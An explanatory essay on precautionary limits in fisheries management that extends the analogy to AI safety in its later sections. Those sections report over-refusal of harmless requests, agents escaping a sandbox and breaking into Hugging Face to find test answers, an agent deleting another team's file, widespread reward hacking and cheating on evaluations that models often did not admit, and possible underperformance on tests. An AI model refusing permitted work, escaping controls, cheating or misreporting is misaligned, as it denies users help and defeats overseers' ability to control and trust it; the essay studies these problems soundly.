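This rule needs a k of about 0.23 or more to hold the less productive stock above 200 tonnes, but a k of 0.15 or less to avoid overshooting with a two-year delay, so no value does both. With a one-year delay, only values from 0.23 to 0.25 do both.

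Precautionary harvest rules are also corrections, and an ordinary one can react too strongly when its data are old. When the manager knew the current biomass, the sloping rule with a full rate of 0.2, a trigger point of 400 tonnes and closure at 200 tonnes brought the stock with r = 0.2 to rest at 333 tonnes. Near that level, the rule cuts the catch by almost half a tonne for every tonne of fish lost. If the manager applies the same rule to biomass figures that are three years old, a stock that starts at 500 tonnes falls to about 180 in year 7, then keeps swinging between roughly 220 and 425 tonnes in cycles of about 16 years. With figures two years old, the stock falls to about 250 tonnes and the swings die out.

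One remedy is a larger buffer. In the three-year case, the stock loses about 50 tonnes a year, so it can lose some 150 tonnes between the measurement and the response. A manager who wants fishing to stop when the stock reaches 200 tonnes therefore has to act when the figures show about 350. This margin is in addition to the buffer for estimation errors, and it would be necessary even if every survey were exact.

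### Forecasting the present

The other remedy is to act on a forecast of where the stock is now. *Resource-harvester cycles caused by delayed knowledge of the harvested population state* (Adamson and Hilker, 2020) models an unregulated resource that grows by about 10% a season when it is scarce. Its harvesters increase their effort when harvesting is profitable and reduce it when it is not. Swings in the resource faded when harvesters knew its current state, but when their knowledge was one season old, the model produced permanent cycles in which they took the resource close to exhaustion, then left it alone for long periods.

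Adamson and Hilker then let the harvesters extend the latest trend in a straight line:

forecast = latest figure + s × (latest figure − the one before)

Here s is the number of seasons the harvesters look ahead. With a one-season delay, looking one season ahead was enough to make the swings fade again, but with a three-season delay, they had to look almost three seasons ahead. With a four-season delay, no value of s removed the cycles. Looking too far ahead also caused harm, since with a one-season delay the cycles came back once s exceeded about ten.

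The harvesters in this model know the old figures exactly, which makes the method look better than it is. To forecast two years ahead, they take three times the latest figure and subtract twice the one before. If each figure has an independent error of 25%, the error of the forecast is √(3² + 2²) = 3.6 times as large, or about 90%. ICES's scientists use a fuller forecast that follows each age group, but Kell and colleagues simulated quotas based on forecasts of that kind, and some of the stocks still cycled or collapsed.

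A manager can often do better by counting the cuts already made. In the example with k = 0.5 and a two-year delay, the figures available in year 2 still show 400 tonnes. But the manager knows that the fleet has taken 50 tonnes a year since that measurement, against a surplus of 100, so the stock should now be at 500 and needs no further cut. This calculation removes the overshoot if the surplus really is 100. If r has fallen to 0.2, the stock is still at about 396 tonnes, and a manager who trusts the calculation doubles the catch. Relying more on a model to make up for a delay makes errors in the model matter more, and the delay also postpones the data that would reveal them.

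### Overshoot without competitors

People seldom do even the simple arithmetic. The usual explanation for overfishing is the tragedy of the commons, the same incentive that led the mackerel states to exceed the scientific advice. Erling Moxnes, an economist at the University of Bergen, designed experiments that removed this incentive. In *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons* (1998), 83 people each had exclusive rights to their own copy of the same simulated, previously unfished stock. Most came from the Norwegian fisheries sector, among them boat owners, regulators and researchers. They still built fleets on average 60% too large, and reduced the stock to 15% below its best level.

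Moxnes (2012), in *The Tragedy of Overshoots*, explains such results by comparing them to filling a glass through a funnel. Someone who closes the tap when the glass is full will spill water, because the funnel still holds some. They should close it when the glass and funnel together hold enough water to fill the glass. In the fishing experiment, the boats corresponded to the funnel. The participants' choices fitted a simple rule of buying more boats as long as profits were growing, and profits were large and still rising when they should have stopped buying.

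The experiment did not vary the delay, so it cannot show that delay caused the overshoot. A later experiment by Moxnes and a colleague, which tested short and long delays, comes closer. High-school students tried to reach a set blood alcohol level in a simulator, where alcohol passes through the stomach before it enters the blood. They overshot the goal by 86% on average. With either delay, their behaviour fit well with a rule of drinking according to the gap between the goal and the current blood level, while ignoring the alcohol still in the stomach.

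*Crisis Management of a Renewable Resource* (Moxnes) describes an experiment in which 48 people each set reindeer quotas for a district where others had already let overgrazing strip the lichen. Their goal was to earn as much as possible over the long run. All of them allowed too many reindeer. On average they earned 29% of what the best policy would have brought, and half earned less than 10%. Lichen accumulates from year to year and recovers only while it grows faster than the reindeer eat it, but many participants seemed to assume that a smaller herd would immediately mean more lichen.

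Half of the participants also received exact figures for how fast lichen regrows at each level of abundance. They earned almost three times as much as the others, but still only 43% of the maximum. So part of the loss came from not knowing the growth curve rather than from misunderstanding the dynamics. A separate explanation of how the lichen system works made no significant difference. Fishery managers rarely have such exact figures, and Moxnes thinks the figures would probably have helped less if presented as highly uncertain.

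*Challenges for sustainability* (2023) describes the underlying habit as "wait and see". It reports an experiment in which expert advice to act early led people to manage a resource more sustainably, but most of the benefit disappeared when other advisers defended waiting. Letting resource users communicate and punish each other often produces cooperation in simpler experiments, but *Why do you keep punishing me?* found that it did not prevent overinvestment and overexploitation in a setting with delays and uncertainty.

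These experiments strengthen the case for fixing harvest rules in advance, since a formula can account for boats on order or cuts already made. They also suggest that people with the same habit may write the same mistake into a rule, which is a reason to test the rule in a simulation that includes the delays.

### Caps on yearly changes

Many fisheries limit how much a quota can change in one year. A cap gives processors and boat owners time to plan, and keeps a noisy survey from causing a jump that the next survey reverses. But it also slows warranted corrections. Halving a quota takes seven years under a 10% cap and four under a 20% cap. The 70% cut that ICES advised for mackerel in 2025 would have taken 12 years under a 10% cap.

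Kell, Pilling and colleagues (2006), in *An evaluation of multi-annual management strategies for ICES roundfish stocks*, tested caps of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% on yearly quota changes for the eight stocks from their earlier simulations. The looser caps usually made little difference, and the effect of the tighter ones depended on the stock. For the two hake stocks, quotas changed so little from year to year that the caps hardly ever applied. For eastern Baltic cod, a 10% cap reduced yield during the recovery because quotas could not rise as fast as the stock. For North Sea cod, a cap delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

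The clearest warning comes from simulations of North Sea saithe. Without a cap on quota changes, the stock went to its expected level and stayed there. With a 10% cap, the stock did well for years because the quota started low and lagged behind the stock's growth. Judged by its first decade, the cap would have seemed precautionary. But the quota eventually caught up, and when a run of poor recruitment then reduced the stock, the cap kept the quota from falling as quickly, and the stock collapsed.

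A cap can also make catches less stable over the long run. The tighter caps produced slower and larger swings in stock and yield. The earlier *Evaluation of multiple management objectives for Northeast Atlantic flatfish stocks* (Kell, Pastoors and colleagues, 2005) found similar slow cycles with a 10% cap. The cap slows corrections in both directions, so a falling quota stays too high for years, then stays too low for years after the stock has recovered. The small yearly changes add up to large ones over a decade, though the industry gets more warning of them.

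Kell and colleagues suggest that a depleted stock may need an asymmetric cap, which lets quotas fall quickly but rise slowly, though they had not tested one. This makes sense for protecting the stock, since cutting a quota too slowly may remove the fish on which all later catches depend, while raising it too slowly only leaves fish in the sea. But if the survey is noisy, such a rule would cut the quota at once after every false alarm and take years to restore it.

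### Delayed feedback in machine learning

Computer scientists have usually asked how much a delay adds to regret. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, give the example of a program that places advertisements on web pages and has to serve more users before it learns whether earlier ones clicked. They found that how much regret a delay adds depends on how the rewards are generated.

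If each action's rewards are random draws from a fixed distribution, the delay only adds a term to the regret, because an old result is as informative as a new one and the learner is just a few results behind. If the rewards can change in any way, the delay multiplies the regret. The worst case is a world that changes in blocks as long as the delay, so that every result describes a block that has already ended.

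For that harder case, Joulani and colleagues run several copies of an ordinary learning algorithm. A copy that has made a choice waits for its result, and another copy makes the next choice. With a constant delay of three rounds, four copies take turns, and none of them ever experiences a delay. If an ordinary algorithm has a regret of at most f(n) after n rounds, and at most G results are outstanding at any time, the combined regret is at most

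(G + 1) × f(n / (G + 1))

Many algorithms have an f(n) close to √n, which gives a regret of about 1,000 over a million rounds without delay. With a delay of 99 rounds, the formula gives 100 × √10,000 = 10,000. In the unchanging world, the same delay would add about 99 to the original 1,000, if the constant in the bound were 1. No algorithm can do much better than the multiplied bound when the learner sees the rewards of all the actions, but Joulani and colleagues do not know whether their bound is the best possible when it sees only the reward of its own action.

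Later research, such as *Exploiting Curvature in Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (2025), has extended this theory to other learning problems. Even the multiplied regret is small by the standards of a fishery. A loss of 10,000 over a million rounds averages 1% per round, and that average keeps shrinking as the learner continues.

The bounds are mild because they leave out traps and assume that a bad choice loses one round's reward without affecting later rounds. The copies also depend on the rounds being separate in this way. Four managers who took turns setting the catch for one stock would still face delay, because each would be measuring the effects of the other three managers' catches.

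Delayed feedback matters more when harm can be lasting. The SafeOpt learner certified action 5 because it assumed too gentle a slope. With immediate feedback, it tries the action once, measures a harm far above the limit and stops. If results arrive ten trials late, it may try the action 11 times before it sees the first result. In ordinary learning, it would lose at most 11 units of reward out of perhaps a million. But if each violation has a 5% chance of leading to a trap, the delay raises the chance of being trapped from 5% to 43%.

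A cautious learner can avoid this by trying a new action once, then returning to proven ones until the result is in. The delay then slows learning instead of making it less safe. In the SafeOpt example, each expansion of the safe set would take 11 trials instead of one. This approach works when a single trial reveals the full harm of an action within a known time.

A catch quota does not meet that condition. The two stocks in the first example were the same size after a year at 75 tonnes, and it took about ten years of surveys to tell them apart. During those years, fishing was damaging the poorer stock.

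## What does too much caution cost, and how would anyone find out?

A manager who waits for slow results before raising the catch, or who keeps a large buffer, gives up fish in the meantime. The Schaefer model shows how many. If s is the stock as a share of its unfished level, then

sustainable yield ÷ maximum sustainable yield = 4s(1 − s)

A stock held at 70% of its unfished level yields 4 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 84% of the maximum catch, but at 90% it yields only 36%. The productive stock in the earlier examples yields at most 100 tonnes a year. Keeping 700 tonnes in the sea instead of 500 reduces the annual catch by 16 tonnes, and keeping another 200 tonnes there reduces it by 48 more.

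The first step is less of a sacrifice than it looks, because fish are easier to catch when there are more of them. To hold the stock at 700 tonnes, the fleet fishes at 60% of the rate that gives the maximum yield, so it lands 84% of the maximum catch with about 60% of the effort.

These figures depend on the shape of the curve. In Fox's model, the yield peaks at a smaller stock size, so a large stock is further from the peak and caution gives up more yield. Each column below gives the yield as a share of that model's maximum.

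| Stock, as a share of its unfished level | Schaefer | Fox |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 94% |
| 60% | 96% | 83% |
| 70% | 84% | 68% |
| 80% | 64% | 49% |
| 90% | 36% | 26% |

Hilborn (2010), in *Pretty Good Yield and exploited fishes*, gave the flat top of such curves a name. A "pretty good yield" is at least 80% of the maximum, and Hilborn found that stocks generally provide it anywhere between 20% and 50% of their unfished size. The range hardly depended on how fast the fish grow, mature or die. It depended mainly on how strongly recruitment per adult improves when adults are scarce, and that response is usually strong. Hilborn (2012) cites a companion result, that fishing at half the rate for maximum sustainable yield loses only about 20% of the yield. (The Schaefer model gives 25%.)

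In the Schaefer model, Canada's provisional rule would put the limit estimate at about the bottom of Hilborn's range, since 40% of the best biomass is 20% of the unfished level. A manager who looked only at yield would have little reason to prefer 50% of the unfished level to 20%, so one who also worried about the limit could move to 50%, the top of the range, and lose almost no yield.

### Catch that fleets leave in the sea

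*Global status of groundfish stocks* (Hilborn, Hively and colleagues, 2021) gives the largest estimate of forgone catch. It covers cod, pollock, hake, flatfish, rockfish and their relatives. For 237 stocks with usable reference levels, it calculates the yield each would eventually give if fishing stayed at its current rate. The total was 76% of the possible maximum, a loss of 2.9 million tonnes a year. Overfishing accounted for 15% of the loss and light fishing of healthy stocks for 67%. The rest came from depleted stocks that managers were rebuilding.

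Measuring the loss by weight exaggerates the contrast, because the lightly fished stocks are worth less per tonne. In the same study's dollar figures, overfishing accounts for about 28% of the loss and light fishing for 50%. The calculation also assumes that the stock assessments are accurate. If some of the "healthy" stocks are smaller than assessed, as Edgar and colleagues found for many stocks, part of the forgone catch doesn't exist.

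Much of the rest has little to do with excessive caution. The biggest opportunity is pollock in the eastern Bering Sea, where an overall cap of 2 million tonnes on all species keeps the catch below the scientific advice. Boats often catch several species together, so the weakest stock limits fishing on the others. Managers may also want to leave food for other animals or protect the seabed. Hilborn and colleagues therefore call their total an aspirational goal. Fleets also sometimes catch less than their quotas allow. *Effects of Management Tactics on Meeting Conservation Objectives* estimates that Alaskan groundfish fleets lost about 9% of their potential revenue this way.

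Comparing two rules for the same fishery, as the sablefish tests in British Columbia did, better isolates the losses caused by caution. Nobody has made such a comparison for most stocks.

### The lowered limit for northern cod

Northern cod has become a test of whether a long period of caution was excessive. The old limit estimate was the average spawning biomass of the 1980s, the last time scientists had seen good recruitment. In October 2023 government scientists extended their model of the stock, which had started in 1983, back to 1954. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern (2J3KL) Atlantic Cod Assessment Framework* (2024) reports that they then replaced the old limit with 40% of the biomass that gives the maximum sustainable yield. By the new standard, the stock in 2021 was at 1.16 times the limit, with a 29% chance of being below it.

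The first assessment to use the new limit was Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2024* (2024). Its estimates of the stock's size since 1983 were largely the same as before. But the old limit was roughly 40% higher than the new one, so the scientists now concluded that the stock had been above its limit since 2016.

Canada lifted the moratorium in 2024 with a quota of 18,000 tonnes and raised it to 38,000 the next year. The scientists met again in March 2026, and Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimated spawning biomass at 542,000 tonnes, 2.3 times the limit (95% interval 1.4 to 3.7). That June the government raised the quota to 59,000 tonnes. The Government of Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) explained that the stock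 was in the "healthy zone", above 80% of the best biomass, for the first time since 1992.

On one reading, Canada had been too cautious and corrected the mistake. Jake Rice, formerly the fisheries department's chief scientist, told Sustainable Fisheries UW, a University of Washington website, that colder, fresher water from the Arctic had made the stock less productive even without fishing. Rice said that fishery managers agreed the rebuilding target had become unattainable, but that the department hesitated to revise it. Carey Bonnell of Ocean Choice International, a fishing company, argued that waiting for the stock to return to its mid-twentieth-century biomass would probably mean waiting forever.

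If that is right, fishers still lost fairly little catch to the excess caution. Reported catches from 2016 to 2023, mostly from small inshore fisheries that stayed open under the moratorium, averaged about 11,200 tonnes a year. If Canada had allowed 18,000 tonnes a year, fishers would have landed about 54,000 tonnes more over the eight years, which is less than the 2026 quota. The stock's surplus production was close to zero from 2017 to 2024, so most of the extra catch would have reduced the stock.

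The moratorium was an imperfect test of caution because some fishing took place during it. Hutchings pointed out in 2016 that a limited fishery between 1998 and 2002 had produced fishing mortalities of 0.15 to 0.35, near or above the pre-collapse target, and that removals in some years had probably impaired the recovery.

### The case that only the threshold moved

Two conservation groups cautioned against reading the cod's new classification as a recovery. Oceans North's *New DFO definitions don’t mean Northern cod population is healthy* (2025) objected that the new threshold for a healthy stock was 270,000 tonnes below the former limit, so people were now celebrating stock sizes that had recently caused concern. It noted that managers set this threshold, unlike the limit, and that industry can influence the threshold. Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery*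 (2026) said that the classification had changed more than the amount of cod in the water, and warned that quotas could again rise too fast.

The department and Oceans North give sizes for the old limit that are hard to reconcile. The healthy threshold is defined as twice the limit, so an old limit only 40% above the new one would be below that threshold, not 270,000 tonnes above it. Later cuts to the estimated limit and changes in the scale of the models' biomass estimates may each explain part of the difference.

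Fisheries and Oceans Canada largely accepts its critics' main point, acknowledging that perceived status has tended to improve with each assessment by more than the change in biomass supports. The estimate of the best biomass has kept falling, partly because of changes in natural mortality and fish size, and the limit falls with it. But the 2026 assessment shows cod spawning biomass rising from 338,000 tonnes in 2024 to 542,000 in 2026, so Oceana goes too far in saying that there was no meaningful increase.

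That rise is uncertain. Fishers had returned fewer tags from marked cod than the larger catches should have produced. This suggested a lower fishing mortality than the surveys and catch records did, and because of this conflict, the model's estimates for past years changed with each year's assessment. The scientists dropped all tagging data from 2020 onwards, which stabilised the model, but they do not know why the returns fell. In 2025 Paul Regular, who leads the assessment, estimated that the biomass was about 524,000 tonnes at the start of that year. The 2026 assessment gives a spawning biomass of 449,000 tonnes for the same date. If both figures measure the same thing, the estimate was revised down by 14% in a year.

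*Extending the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Assessment Model* (Regular, 2025) had argued against the new kind of limit. It recommended keeping a limit based on recruitment, set at the spawning biomass that produces half of the maximum predicted number of young fish. Across three models with different assumptions about natural mortality, that limit varied by 48,000 tonnes. The limit based on maximum sustainable yield varied by about 260,000 tonnes, more than the entire limit of roughly 238,000 tonnes that the 2026 figures imply.

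Whether a limit should be lowered when productivity falls depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. If the sea can feed only half as many cod, a stock half its former size may be using all the available food and be unable to reach the old limit. But if small stocks fail because of an Allee effect, the danger point need not fall with the food supply. Regular found no sign of such an effect in northern cod, even at the lowest stock sizes on record, though he thinks this is probably because the stock has not yet been small enough to show it. His finding gives some support to the lower limit. Rice's argument gives less, because a stock that cannot reach a target may still be unsafe at its current size.

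For the next few years, at least, the estimated risk of the larger catch is small. The government says its decision amounts to a total harvest rate of 12%, or about 65,000 tonnes. For a catch close to that, the department projects a 5% chance that the stock will be below its limit at the start of 2029, compared with 3% at the catch authorised for 2025 and 1% with no fishing. The chance that the stock will shrink is 44%, compared with 21% with no fishing. These projections assume that capelin, the small fish that cod eat, remain at their recent average, which includes some of the best years since the collapse.

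### Why excessive caution is hard to detect

Managers eventually notice overfishing because the nets come up empty, but excessive caution produces a healthy stock and steady catches, which look like evidence that the policy is right. Suppose a manager takes 50 tonnes a year from the productive stock, with r = 0.4 and a carrying capacity of 1,000 tonnes. The stock settles at about 854 tonnes. A stock with r = 0.2 and a carrying capacity of 1,207 tonnes would settle at the same level under the same catch. The first can yield 100 tonnes a year and the second only 60, but the manager could not distinguish them even with decades of accurate surveys at 854 tonnes. An old estimate of the unfished stock could help only if its error was well under 20%.

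The manager has to change the catch to find out, which is the probing that Walters and Hilborn proposed in 1975. How much the manager learns depends on the size of the stock when the probe starts. In the first example, catching 75 tonnes a year from each of two unfished stocks produced a gap of only 10% after five years. If both stocks instead start at 500 tonnes, with a known carrying capacity of 1,000, five years of the same catch leaves the stock with r = 0.4 at 618 tonnes and the one with r = 0.2 at 371, a gap of 40%. The second probe is far more informative, but if it runs for ten years, the slower-growing stock falls to about 208 tonnes, just above the estimated limit of 200. Starting from the unfished level, that stock would still be at 575 tonnes after ten years.

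Learning algorithms such as SafeOpt do something similar when they sample at the edge of their safe set. But a fishery manager has to sample for years at a time, and the people whose income depends on the result have a say in the sampling.

### The North West Shelf experiment

Australia came closest to a planned experiment on this scale. From 1972, Taiwanese trawlers worked the continental shelf off the country's north-west coast. *Application of an experimental approach to management of a tropical multispecies fishery* (Sainsbury, 1991) reports that valuable emperors and snappers fell from 40–60% of the research survey catch by weight in the early 1960s to about 10% by 1983, while threadfin bream and lizardfish increased. Sponges and other large seabed animals also became scarcer.

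Several explanations fitted the data. Trawling might have removed the valuable species directly, one group of fish might have suppressed another, or the nets might have destroyed the seabed habitat that the valuable species needed. An Australian fishery using baited traps could catch those species more profitably, but only if they recovered and the trap fishery expanded. Sainsbury modeled each explanation, assigned it a probability, and calculated the expected value of several plans, including what managers would learn from each.

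| Plan | Expected value (millions of Australian dollars) |
|---|---|
| Keep trawling indefinitely | 10.0 |
| Keep trawling for 10 years with yearly surveys, then choose | 29.7 |
| Switch to moderate trap fishing at once | 35.4 |
| Experiment on the whole shelf for 5 years, then choose | 37.4 |
| Experiment on half the shelf for 5 years, then choose | 40.6 |

Both experiments began with two years of no fishing in the test area, followed by three of trapping. Managers learned very little from surveys while trawling continued, because the habitat explanation made no distinctive prediction under those conditions. Experiments shorter than about five years often pointed to the wrong model, and beyond about fifteen years the extra knowledge usually cost more than it was worth. Three of the four types of model implied the same best policy, so knowing which of the three was right had no value.

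The best experiment was worth 15% more than acting at once on the best guess. Knowing everything about the fish immediately would have been worth A$45.8 million, so the experiment captured about half of the possible gain. It also tested the safer direction, by reducing trawling in one area to see whether the fish recovered.

The federal authorities at first considered the existing fishery acceptable. Partly for reasons of their own, they then joined the state in closing one area to foreign trawlers in 1985 and another in 1987, leaving three areas with different fishing histories. Fish increased in the closed areas. Keesing, Althaus and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term recovery of trawled marine communities*, report that analysis of the experiment, which they date from 1986 to 1991, indicated recovery of both the seabed and the fish stocks. Australian trawlers began working in the closed areas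 in 1988, which Sainsbury's original analysis had not anticipated. Managers then kept them out of the western waters so that fish could recover there and the trap fishery could develop.

Sainsbury lists unusual conditions that made this possible. The fish were short-lived and responded quickly, the existing fishery was worth little, and its fleet could go elsewhere. Northern cod has none of these advantages. Canada has more than tripled its quota in two years, but the increase would be a poor probe because capelin became more abundant and the water warmed over the same period. If the stock keeps growing, nobody will know how much of the growth came from the extra food, and the department has no second stock under the old quota for comparison.

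### Why managers seldom run such experiments

Carl Walters spent two decades promoting this approach, known as adaptive management, and recorded how rarely it succeeded. In *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems*, Walters (1997) counted 25 planning exercises, of which seven led to large experiments and two to well-designed ones. Most of the others vanished or never got past refining computer models. In *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?*, Walters (2007) reported more than 100 attempts, most of which had never produced an experiment.

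The earlier paper gives four reasons. Agencies hoped more detailed models would make experiments unnecessary, although several models can fit the same history and still predict different results from a new policy. Experiments seemed expensive or dangerous. Officials and researchers protected their existing programmes. Environmental groups disagreed about what to protect, since an experiment that restores a habitat may threaten a rare species that has come to depend on its altered state. The later paper emphasises decision-makers' reluctance to admit uncertainty and shortages of money for monitoring and of people willing to do the work.

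Some refusals to experiment were sensible. For Pacific halibut, scientists had long disagreed about whether fishing or the environment caused the swings in recruitment. Settling the question would have meant continuing to fish hard while the stock declined, which Walters accepts was too risky. But managers tend to leave out the cost of not experimenting. Environmental groups wanted power stations on the Hudson River to build cooling towers, at up to $1 billion, to protect young fish. If there was even a 10% chance that a court would order the towers, the expected cost of refusing to experiment was $100 million, whereas a trial that altered the stations' refuelling schedule would have cost several million a year.

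A smaller, safer experiment can miss the effect that matters. In 1976 Walters and Hilborn proposed reducing the catch of sockeye salmon throughout Canada's Fraser River to see whether the stocks would rebuild to a much more productive level. Government biologists suggested raising the number of spawning fish at one or a few sites instead. Walters and Hilborn replied that salmon might recolonise abandoned spawning grounds only when the whole river was crowded, so a local trial could fail even if the theory was right. Pink salmon had behaved similarly. A few thousand reached one upriver tributary in the early 1950s, and by the late 1980s several million were returning to that part of the river.

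Walters advocated these experiments, and a low success rate could also mean that many of them were not worth doing. Sainsbury's 15% gain came from a fishery chosen partly because it was so suitable, and a few bad assumptions could have erased the gain. The people who would bear the losses may be better able to judge them. A comment in Sustainable Fisheries UW's *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes* estimates that perhaps 10 of 50 such initiatives changed any policy. It adds that the few whose results managers took seriously all strongly involved fishers and other stakeholders.

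### Harmless requests that AI models refuse

Developers of AI models face the same trade-off when they train a model to refuse dangerous requests. A stricter model helps fewer people do harm but turns away more people who meant none, which researchers call over-refusal. Suppose a model receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A lenient model stops 900 of the harmful ones and refuses 0.5% of the rest, or about 5,000 harmless requests. A strict model stops 990 but refuses 5% of the rest, or about 50,000. For each additional harmful request it stops, the strict model refuses about 500 more harmless ones. That may be worthwhile for requests about biological weapons but not for requests for rude poems, so a single level of strictness for all subjects will be wrong for some of them.

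AI developers can measure excessive caution far more easily than fishery managers can, by writing requests they know to be harmless and counting the refusals. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) does this with 250 safe questions that merely sound alarming, such as how to "kill" a computer process. It also includes 200 unsafe questions, because a model that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the safe questions outright.

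Later work suggests that AI systems can be made safer with less loss of helpfulness. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) added separate filters to a model's inputs and outputs. In automated tests, the filters cut the success rate of attempts to get around the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals in ordinary use rose by 0.38 percentage points. The filters also needed about 24% more computing. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training a model to give as much help as it safely can instead of choosing between a full answer and none. Similarly, a sloping harvest rule allows intermediate levels of fishing between full fishing and closure.

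All of these measurements require someone to know which requests are harmless. That is easy for a question about a computer process, but much harder for a detailed question about a virus, which could come from a student or from someone planning an attack. If the model refuses, the developer never learns what the person would have done with the answer. For questions like this, the developer's caution prevents them from finding out how much is lost by being cautious, as it does for a manager whose stock stays at 854 tonnes.

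## How do current AI systems and their developers handle uncertain limits?

Developers set limits for current AI systems without knowing where serious harm begins. They may put a limit in the wrong place, and a system may ignore a limit or find a way around it.

### Language models in a shared fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) tested whether language models could share a fishery. In its simulation, GovSim, several copies of one model play people who fish the same lake. Each month, every agent privately chooses its catch, and then the agents talk. The remaining fish double by the next month, up to a capacity of 100 tonnes, but the stock collapses permanently if it falls below 5 tonnes. A run lasts at most twelve months. Two other scenarios use a shared pasture and factory pollution.

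If five agents each take 10 tonnes of fish from a full lake, the remaining 50 tonnes grow back to 100. If each takes 12 tonnes a month, the lake holds 80 tonnes in the second month and 40 in the third, when the agents together try to take 60.

In GovSim, most of the models emptied the lake, and even the best kept the resource alive in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents did better when they could talk to each other, and when they were given a prompt based on "universalization", the moral practice of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) explains that this prompt tells each agent how much everyone can take before the resource starts to shrink. An agent with the prompt is therefore told the sustainable catch, which fishery managers spend decades trying to estimate. Even agents without the prompt are given the rate at which the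 fish regrow. GovSim therefore mainly tests foresight and restraint under a known limit, and the early models failed at this even though it is easier than managing a resource whose limit is uncertain.

The same follow-up found that large models could sustain the resource with or without the prompt, while smaller ones failed without it. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still uses the simulation, to study how relationships between agents affect their cooperation, with models such as GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. Those models are well behind the best of late 2026, so the old survival rates are not a guide to what current systems would do.

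### Who sets the limits for working agents?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by itself, for example by writing and running programs. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers controls on the agents that work inside the company, including sandboxes (closed computing environments), classifiers that block certain actions, reviews of proposed code changes, and monitoring after the fact. People design these controls and decide when to change them. An agent may try something else after a failure, and some agents keep notes between tasks, but an agent does not get a larger sandbox by concluding that its earlier actions were harmless. Agents like these resemble a fishing fleet under a quota more than SafeOpt, an algorithm that enlarges its own safe set.

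A sandbox restrains an agent only if the agent cannot escape. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

### How often agents cheat

The security startup Gray Swan measures a milder form of the same behaviour. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score without properly doing the task. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated. These are some of the results:

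| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times. That makes at least 125 runs per model, few enough that the difference between cheating rates of 0.8% and 1.1% could easily be chance, though the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large for that. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a capable agent does not have to have a high rate. But even at 0.8%, an agent that performed 1,000 tasks like these would cheat about eight times.

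The test counts several kinds of behaviour as cheating. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. That agent crossed a boundary without falsifying a measurement. If an agent instead tampers with the program that scores it, people who rely on the score can no longer notice that something is wrong. A hyperstable catch rate also stays high while the stock falls, but an agent that has learned to seek high scores, unlike the fish, may be trying to raise the measurement.

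Other tests suggest that cheating was common among the models of mid-2026. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 such tasks under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 records individually. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so the pass rate overstated their honest performance by almost 60%.

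Kouremetis then told the models not to cheat, and in the strictest version warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still cheated, and four cheated more under an instruction not to cheat. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the computers that ran the test, so an evaluator who watched only for web searches would have overestimated how well the instructions worked. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that the problem may grow if more capable models also get better at finding new ways to cheat.

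This kind of cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, which is the safer error for a developer checking whether the model has become dangerously capable. The dangerous error is when a model does worse on a test than it could. Anthropic's report lists this among its limitations, since the company's models might have stronger hidden capabilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

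### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

Several developers have published safety frameworks in which they specify in advance which capabilities would be too dangerous without strong safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that could help people with basic technical training to make and use a biological weapon. A developer can test for this by asking novices to simulate the main steps, some with the model's help and some without, and comparing the two groups' success rates.

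Such a trial gives a rough estimate. Suppose 50 novices work alone and 5 succeed, while 50 others work with the model and 15 succeed. The estimated effect is 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 35. The developer must also decide how large an effect is intolerable, and cannot do so by testing more novices.

Anthropic's framework has an early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model should reach this threshold before it becomes seriously dangerous, so the threshold works much like the trigger point in a harvest rule, and the distance between the threshold and serious danger is the buffer. ICES can base its buffer on past errors in stock assessments, but AI developers have no comparable record because no model has yet caused a catastrophe that would show where the limit was.

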